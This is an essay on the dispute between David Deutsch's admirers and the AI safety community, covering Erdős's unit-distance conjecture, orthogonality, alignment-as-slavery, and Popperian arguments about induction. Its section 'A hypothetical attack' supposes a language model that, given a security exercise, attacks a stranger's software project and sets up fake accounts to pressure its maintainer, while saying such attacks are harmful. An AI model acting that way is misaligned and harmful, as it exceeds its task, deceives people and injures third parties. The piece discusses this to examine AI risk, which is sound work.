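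In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. He had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance one, which gives about 2n pairs. If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, a point five steps along the row is at distance one, and so is a point three steps across and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each such point away from the edge then has 12 partners, which gives about 6n pairs.

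With larger grids and better-chosen spacings, Erdős could make the number of pairs grow slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that nobody could do much better. If u(n) is the largest possible number of pairs, the conjecture was that, for every positive number δ, however small,

u(n) ≤ n^(1+δ)

once n is large enough. Since the conjecture is false, there is some fixed δ for which ever larger sets of points break this limit.

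Timothy Gowers, a leading mathematician, advised colleagues to sit down before reading the news and noted that many mathematicians had tried the problem. Deutsch replied, "Amazing". Shapira had publicly asked Deutsch whether the result was new knowledge, and someone else had asked whether it changed his philosophical view of AI models. Shapira complained on his livestream that Deutsch had replied to Gowers and not to him.

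The answer to Shapira's question is surely yes. Most experts had believed the opposite, so the model can't have copied the result from its training data. If the proof is just a recombination of known mathematics, so are most human proofs. OpenAI also published an abridged record of the model's reasoning. Shapira's producer, who had skimmed it, said it ran to 150 pages and showed the model considering which existing theories might suit the problem. If Hall believes, as Shapira reports, that AI creates no new knowledge of any kind, this result refutes his position.

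One can still argue, more narrowly, that proving a theorem is different from creating an explanatory theory. A proof shows that a statement follows from axioms, and a computer can check every step without understanding any of them. The theory that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons was a guess about the world, and no procedure could have proved it true. Erdős had also supplied the problem and an exact standard for solving it, whereas whoever first thought of the tilt had to notice that there was something to explain.

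Shapira's accusation that sceptics moved the goalposts is unfair to Deutsch, though it would be fair to anyone who first drew this distinction after May 2026. In *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch wrote that mathematicians are after explanation, and that certainty is not the aim even in mathematics. In "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, he defined the missing ability as producing new explanations. His example was a program that could produce a publishable new explanation of dark matter, and he said that no amount of improvement at the tasks programs already performed would amount to this. The quantum gravity example in his exchange with Altman is of the same kind.

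His judgement of what AI could do without that ability seems to have been worse. According to a listener's comment under Tanett's episode, he thought ChatGPT could not do the 90 per cent of a programmer's job that is "hackwork". That opinion has proved a poor guide to where the technology was going. The distinction between theorems and explanations also isn't entirely clear-cut. Some proofs do explain why a result is true, and Deutsch's account of mathematics implies that those are the ones worth having. A Deutschian who claims that the machine's proof explains nothing would have to read it and argue the point.

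Whether the proof counts as creating knowledge matters less to the dispute about danger, though. Finding a flaw in a bank's software is more like finding a counterexample to a conjecture than inventing quantum theory, because an attacker knows what would count as success and can check each attempt. After the result of May 2026, Hall can still call such a system a tool, but he needs a separate argument for calling it "dumb" and "easily thwarted".

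### Persons with bad aims

A further question is whether a machine that became a person in Deutsch's sense would be moral. In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and it is hard to see why such skill should make anything kind. Deutschians object to this definition. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Deutschians argue that if it could outwit humanity but could never ask whether paperclips are worth making, there would be a thought it could not think, so it would not be a universal explainer.

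This is a good objection to the idea that a person would keep one fixed goal for ever. But being able to question a goal doesn't determine what the person will conclude. People who reconsider what they want usually judge it by other things they want, and a mind that started with very different wants could criticise itself for a long time without becoming friendly. To conclude that open-minded beings will be kind, Deutsch must also assume that minds can discover moral truths by correcting their errors, and that they will act on the truths they discover. He thinks morality is objective, and in *The Beginning of Infinity* he attributes all evils to a lack of knowledge. His opponents can accept that minds can discover moral truths and still doubt that they will act on them.

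Human history also poses a problem for the hopeful view. On Deutsch's account, nearly every human being is a universal explainer, including the people who ran death camps. In "Creative Blocks" he accepted that one exceptionally creative person could do enormous harm by turning to evil, and said that the battle between good and evil ideas would continue whatever hardware the ideas ran on. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether a hostile artificial person would pose a new problem, or the old one that societies handle with argument, law and, when necessary, force.

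Those remedies work because no criminal is much more capable than everyone else put together. An AGI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and it could copy itself. Deutschians reply that people could use the same hardware to speed up their own thinking. Perhaps they could eventually, but the timing problem applies here too, because a program in a data centre would have that hardware on its first day, while nobody yet knows how to attach it to a brain.

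A related dispute is over whether it is useful to describe such a mind in terms of goals. In *AI superseding humanity is a good*, Shapira compared a superintelligence to a chess program whose moves he can't predict but which he expects to win. His guest, an accelerationist who goes by Lumpenspace, replied that a mouse might similarly model a human as an agent that will win at taking cheese. This is a fair reason not to assume that a greater mind would want what we compete for. But the mouse would be right to expect to lose the cheese whenever a human wanted it, and people often harm mice while thinking about something else.

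Neither side can prove its case. The first part of Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), an interview with Deutsch by Ravikant and Hall, is headed "Proving Something About AGI is Inherently Impossible". If that is true, nobody can prove that AGI would be safe or that it would be hostile. The orthogonality thesis doesn't prove hostility either. It implies that we can't infer kindness from intelligence, but it doesn't establish how likely each goal is. For that, Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on their further argument about how training works.

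Deutschians also object to alignment on moral grounds. They say that if an AGI is a person, engineering it to want what its makers want is a form of slavery. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, answered that the same reasoning would condemn parents for raising children to share their values. Some Deutschians would partly accept that conclusion. In the 1990s Deutsch helped to found Taking Children Seriously, a movement that opposes coercing children. Its supporters distinguish improving a child's own judgement from forcing a conclusion on the child.

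Häggström's answer still works against the broad form of the objection. Parents who never coerce a child still pass on a language, examples and a sense of what matters. The makers of an AGI would have even less chance of staying neutral, because they would be building a mind that must start with some dispositions. The objection has more force against keeping an existing person from changing its mind, or making it work under threat of deletion. It doesn't apply to systems that aren't persons. On the Deutschians' own view, no AI system so far is a person, so they have no reason to object when developers train today's models to behave well.

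### A hypothetical attack

A hypothetical case is relevant to both halves of the dilemma. Suppose testers give a language model internet access and a security exercise to complete. To finish the exercise, the model submits malicious code to a stranger's software project and sets up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When the testers separately ask it about attacks like this, the model answers that they are harmful.

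Hall could reasonably point out that people gave the model its task and its internet access, and could take both away. But the model attacked a stranger's project without being told to, and deceived people along the way. The victim would be no safer if the model were a tool rather than a person.

We can learn much less from this case about a person in Deutsch's sense. Hall and Deutsch wouldn't count such a model as a person, so they could say it had learned to produce sentences about harm without any moral understanding. That may be right, but it makes a practical problem worse. Their reason for not fearing an artificial person is that people could reason with it, and the first evidence that reasoning had worked would be the person's agreement. The imagined model also agrees, when asked, that attacks like its own are harmful. Humans also do things they know are wrong, and a newly built person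 might too.

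## How Deutschians and the AI safety community see each other

Each side also has a theory about why the other goes wrong. In his RatFest talk, Hall spent about nine minutes on a chapter called "The Big Questions and the new Priesthoods", just before turning to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. "Priesthoods" suggests experts who expect the public to take their pronouncements on trust. This is a serious charge from a fallibilist, and it fits Hall's other complaints that forecasts of catastrophe are prophecy and that almost nobody in AI thinks the philosophy of science matters.

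The priest label doesn't suit AI 2027 very well, because its writers have published lists of the predictions they got wrong. The complaint about philosophy may be fair to many engineers, but Bostrom is a philosopher, and he thanked Deutsch in the acknowledgements of *Superintelligence* for advice on the book.

That last detail comes from a hostile source, Alan Forrester's *Notes on “Superintelligence” by Nick Bostrom* (2016), which goes through the book chapter by chapter. Forrester, another admirer of Deutsch, is much ruder than he needs to be. He calls parts of the book "trash" and describes the AI researchers Bostrom surveyed as people who have failed to make AI. But he also has arguments. One is that if a superintelligence could understand things we never could, those things would affect everything we study, so we couldn't properly understand anything. This seems too strong, since Darwin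 explained natural selection without knowing how inheritance worked. A Deutschian can answer that Darwin didn't know about genetics but could have understood it. Even so, people can evidently understand one thing well without understanding something else that affects it.

Forrester also doubts that faster thinking would be much use, since people thought for thousands of years without making much progress. When a reader objected that speed combined with good methods would matter a lot, another reader quoted a calculation in reply. If an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person is worth a hundred people, then one that thinks a billion times faster adds only

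10^9 / (7 × 10^9) = 1/7

to the thinking power of a world of seven billion. The division is correct, but the comparison leaves out the order in which ideas come. Seven billion people can't start on the tenth step of a problem until somebody has finished the ninth, and a very fast mind could have finished all ten by then.

### A LessWrong user on Deutsch

In August 2020 a LessWrong user posted notes, originally written for a friend, on a talk by Deutsch. The post scored a modest 21 points and drew 52 comments. It is one person's reaction, and the user had not read *The Beginning of Infinity*, but it contains three complaints that Deutschians need to answer.

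The first is overconfidence. The user had the impression that critical rationalists often let themselves fully believe theories that are probably wrong, trusting that a community of people who do the same will correct one another's errors. A defender replied that critical rationalism tells people to hold every theory tentatively. Both could be right, because someone can believe they are fallible and still never sound unsure. The Fallible Pieces essay, which is sympathetic to Deutsch, describes him telling Sam Harris in an interview that Harris had made three different arguments, all wrong.

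The same essay calls the community around Deutsch's ideas "cultish", though it blames his fans more than Deutsch, and notes the irony that some of them seem to treat him as infallible. Its milder and more useful criticism is that Deutschians probably know much more about Popper and Deutsch than about anyone else. If so, that is a problem by Popper's own standards, since people who know few rival ideas will struggle to find the errors in their own.

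The second complaint is that Deutsch's idea of AGI is "utterly anthropomorphic". A defender answered that his theory has nothing to do with humans in particular, and that the book discusses an AGI thinking 20,000 times faster than we do. That is a good defence of the definition of a universal explainer. The complaint has more force against the hope that an AGI would adopt our morality if we reasoned with it, because the only minds we have changed by argument are human.

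The third is that Deutsch ignores decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its goals and what it knows. The user thought Deutsch was treating values as tools that weaken their owner if the values are wrong, contrary to the orthogonality thesis, and summed this up as "Right Makes Might". Deutschians have some evidence that this view is true of societies. Soviet biology, for example, suffered for decades because Stalin's government protected Trofim Lysenko's theories from criticism. But a machine that wanted paperclips could welcome criticism of its factories and its physics while having no interest in whether its goal was a good one.

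A passage on Haggstrom's blog (2022) makes a similar complaint about Deutsch's claim that humans and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense". It objects to that phrase in particular, and adds that Deutsch seems to have fallen in love with his own abstractions. The objection is good, since speed and the ability to copy oneself are surely important. The remark about love is a guess about Deutsch's psychology and doesn't show that he is wrong.

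The LessWrong user also noticed some agreement between Deutsch and AI safety researchers. Deutsch concludes that an AI would have to learn its values, and the user pointed out that researchers such as Stuart Russell were already working on ways for machines to do this.

### Whether LessWrong has answered the Popperians

One person who replied, a former student of Deutsch, said he had tried several times to get clear answers from LessWrong about the Popperian criticisms of induction and had mostly failed. He offered to have a long discussion aimed at reaching a conclusion. He had been complaining about LessWrong's lack of clear answers for years. Writing as curi (2017), he posted *Open Letter to MIRI + Tons of Interesting Discussion* on LessWrong, addressed to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The post's score fell to −12, but it drew 162 comments. Another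 LessWrong post, *Any Good Criticism of Karl Popper’s Epistemology?*, argues that every criticism of Popper so far is either mistaken or already answered, and that many critics have hardly read him.

People clearly did reply, despite the charge that nobody had, so the question is whether the replies were any good. Induction, in its simplest form, is the principle that what has happened before will go on happening. Deutsch's counterexample is that every year he had seen up to 1999 began with "19", yet he did not expect the next one to. He knew how calendars work, and from that explanation he could tell which pattern would continue.

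The LessWrong user accepted that the simple principle is incomplete and thought that Solomonoff induction supplies the rest. This is an idealised method of prediction that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data. A program p that is |p| bits long starts with the weight

w(p) = 2^(−|p|)

so each extra bit halves a program's weight. The method throws out every program whose output contradicts the data, and predicts with the ones that are left, in proportion to their weights. A program ten bits shorter than its rival starts with 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight. This gives a precise meaning to the advice to prefer simple theories, and it answers the complaint that Bayesians can only rank hypotheses somebody has already thought of, because every computable hypothesis is on the list from the start.

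But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. According to the user, a Popperian friend raised this problem, and the user replied that a program can be translated into another language by adding an interpreter of fixed length. That is true, but the interpreter can be any length, and the user admitted not knowing how to set a reasonable limit on it. Enough evidence will eventually outweigh the choice of language, unless the two theories being compared make the same predictions, in which case the language alone determines which one ranks higher.

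Another participant, who was neither a Popperian nor much of a Bayesian, pointed out that nobody can run the method without an infinite brain, and that a program which outputs the right data isn't what scientists mean by a theory. The same person was just as critical of the Popperians, arguing that simple organisms and algorithms predict the future from the past all the time, so some kind of induction must exist. A Popperian can reply that such organisms have built-in guesses about which patterns will continue, and that evolution found those guesses by trial and error. This is reasonable, but it comes close to agreeing that prediction from past data works and disagreeing about what to call it.

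The Popperians did get answers, and they had the stronger argument about the choice of language. Some still felt ignored, seemingly because the two sides disagreed about what counts as an answer. One defender of Deutsch explained that if an idea faces ten criticisms and someone answers nine, the tenth is as damaging as all ten were. On this view, someone who leaves a discussion early is refusing to correct an error, either their own or the other person's. Bayesians don't feel the same obligation. One replied that people examine a criticism when they think it is worth the time, not merely because nobody has answered it.

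This helps explain some of the bad manners. One participant discovered that the former student kept a public list of people who had left his forum, and was glad never to have posted personal details there. The former student presumably saw the list as a record of unfinished arguments, but it looked like a "wall of shame" to a newcomer. Hall was not involved in any of this, and the defender who explained the rule about criticisms warned that other critical rationalists dispute some of these views.

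The two approaches also differ over what to do when rival theories recommend different actions. The defender suggested acting on the theory that would do less damage if it were wrong. The LessWrong user replied that maximising expected utility already gives damage exactly the right weight. The Bayesian argument is stronger. A rule that considered damage but not the likelihood of each error would keep everyone indoors, because the worst result of going for a walk is much worse than the worst result of staying in.

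### A convert's post on the Effective Altruism Forum

The former believer in AI catastrophe posted the summary of Hall's AI 2027 series on the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 November 2025. The summary's author had read *Superintelligence* when it came out and had thought for about a decade that AI was the greatest threat to humanity. Deutsch's work changed the author's mind. Hall's series came much later and mainly supplied clear examples. By then the author was active in critical rationalist circles and a friend of the Conjecture Institute's founder.

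The post compares the belief that scaled-up language models will become minds with the old belief that maggots arise from meat. It also argues that the idea of a machine that could master physics but not see why murder is wrong makes no sense. The forum listed the post with eight points and 16 comments, while a post from the same day about caring for insects had 178 points. The low score might mean readers found the argument weak, had heard it before, or disliked how it was written.

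Several commenters disliked the writing. One said it seemed heavily AI-assisted, and the author agreed and asked whether that was a problem. Another replied that people who write this way underestimate how obvious it is and how much it puts readers off. The author then posted a reply in two versions, one written alone and one edited by a language model, and the commenter much preferred the first. This took up a good part of the discussion, though it has no bearing on whether Deutsch is right. People hoping to persuade a sceptical forum would probably do better to write their own posts.

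The exchange about motives was more productive. In the original post, the author wrote that AI 2027 proposes slowing AI down, a universal basic income and unified global governance, and that this agenda suits the big AI companies because regulation protects them from new competitors. A commenter who agreed with nearly everything else objected that the scenario's writers were obviously sincere. The author accepted the criticism and added two corrections, one about the policies and one about a claim that doom stories spread because they are exciting. In the first, the author explicitly rejected Hall's attribution of cynical motives. The author also told the commenter that it would be unfair to presume others were insincere after sincerely holding the same views for years.

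The attribution comes from somebody who admires Hall and recommends his series, so there is little reason to think they invented it, though Hall's own wording may have been more careful. Either way, the charge was a poor one. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. If regulation would help the big companies, that is a reason to check the regulations carefully, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

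Popper would have disliked the charge too. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he complained about Marxists who explained away their opponents' arguments by class interest, and psychoanalysts who explained them away by repression, because anyone who does this can ignore every criticism. People on the other side are also tempted to dismiss arguments this way. The LessWrong user from 2020 admitted that their first impression of anyone who claims a universal morality would bring machines into harmony with us is that the person is lying to sell books, but immediately added that this was probably not the case.

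The sympathetic commenter had also looked for serious discussion of *The Beginning of Infinity* by academic philosophers and found very little, which Deutschians can't blame on rationalists. The author hadn't seen any substantial critiques either, and suggested that Deutsch's admirers might not be the best people to ask. Deutsch's former student then said that Deutsch had mentored him for a decade and that he had helped with the book, but that he was no longer a fan. He left a list of his criticisms, some about misquotation.

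Former doomers don't always get a cool reception. In Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, another former doomer says their essay about leaving the camp drew hundreds of responses, and calls the criticisms mostly very good. Those criticisms led the writer to abandon one part of the argument and defend another more strongly.

### Disagreements among Popperians

Hall's critics include people who share his philosophy. Masrani and Hall exchanged blog posts in 2023 about predicting human behaviour. In May 2025, Masrani and Chugg spent two episodes of Increments, just over three hours in all, on Hall's conversation with the philosopher Peter Boghossian about confidence and evidence. Boghossian is known for asking people how confident they are in a belief and then what that confidence is based on.

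Their main example was the eclipse of 1919. Einstein's general relativity predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure, and Arthur Eddington's expeditions got results much closer to Einstein's. For a strict Popperian, the measurements counted against the Newtonian figure but gave Einstein's theory no support. Yet physicists became more confident in it, and Masrani and Chugg cite a paper according to which the wider scientific community took more than 40 years to be convinced.

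Hall has long held that evidence can't support a theory. Masrani and Chugg agree with him that nobody can turn confidence into mathematics, but they still think confidence is useful. They discuss it as a kind of implicit knowledge, and as something that depends on the experiments that might have falsified a theory. This position is sensible, but harder for a Popperian to hold than it looks. If a theory deserves more confidence after surviving a severe test, then the result of the test has done something very like supporting it. The remaining disagreement with the Bayesians is over whether to put a number on the change in confidence. The second episode also covers whether anyone can "derive" moral facts, and at least one of the hosts evidently objected to that word.

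Three months earlier they had invited on a much more thorough critic, Kasra, who writes the blog Bits of Wonder. His essay "The Deutschian Deadend" argued that critical rationalism will go down as an ambitious project that failed. He bet that Popper's theory of knowledge, and Deutsch's additions to it, will stay in the footnotes of the history of philosophy. But a theory's fame is a bad test of whether it is true. The episode's notes also quote a neuroscientist, evidently John Eccles, who credited Popper with persuading him to make his electrical theory of how nerve cells communicate precise enough for experiments to refute. His own laboratory helped refute it in 1951, and Eccles was delighted.

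Kasra's better argument is about certainty. He grants that we can't be perfectly certain which room we are in, or that the Earth is not flat, but thinks it silly to say that we have no claim at all on the truth of such beliefs. He also denies Deutsch's claim that every scientific argument assumes the falsity of solipsism, the theory that only one's own mind exists. He points out that astronomers work perfectly well without settling metaphysical questions. Deutsch could answer that astronomers take the existence of planets for granted, and that this is the assumption he meant. But he would still need to explain why we are right to rely on some conjectures so much more than others. The episode later covered a "hierarchy of reliability" among fields and the Deutschian community's reaction to the essay. The hosts also distinguished Popper and Deutsch from people they called "Deutsch's bulldogs".
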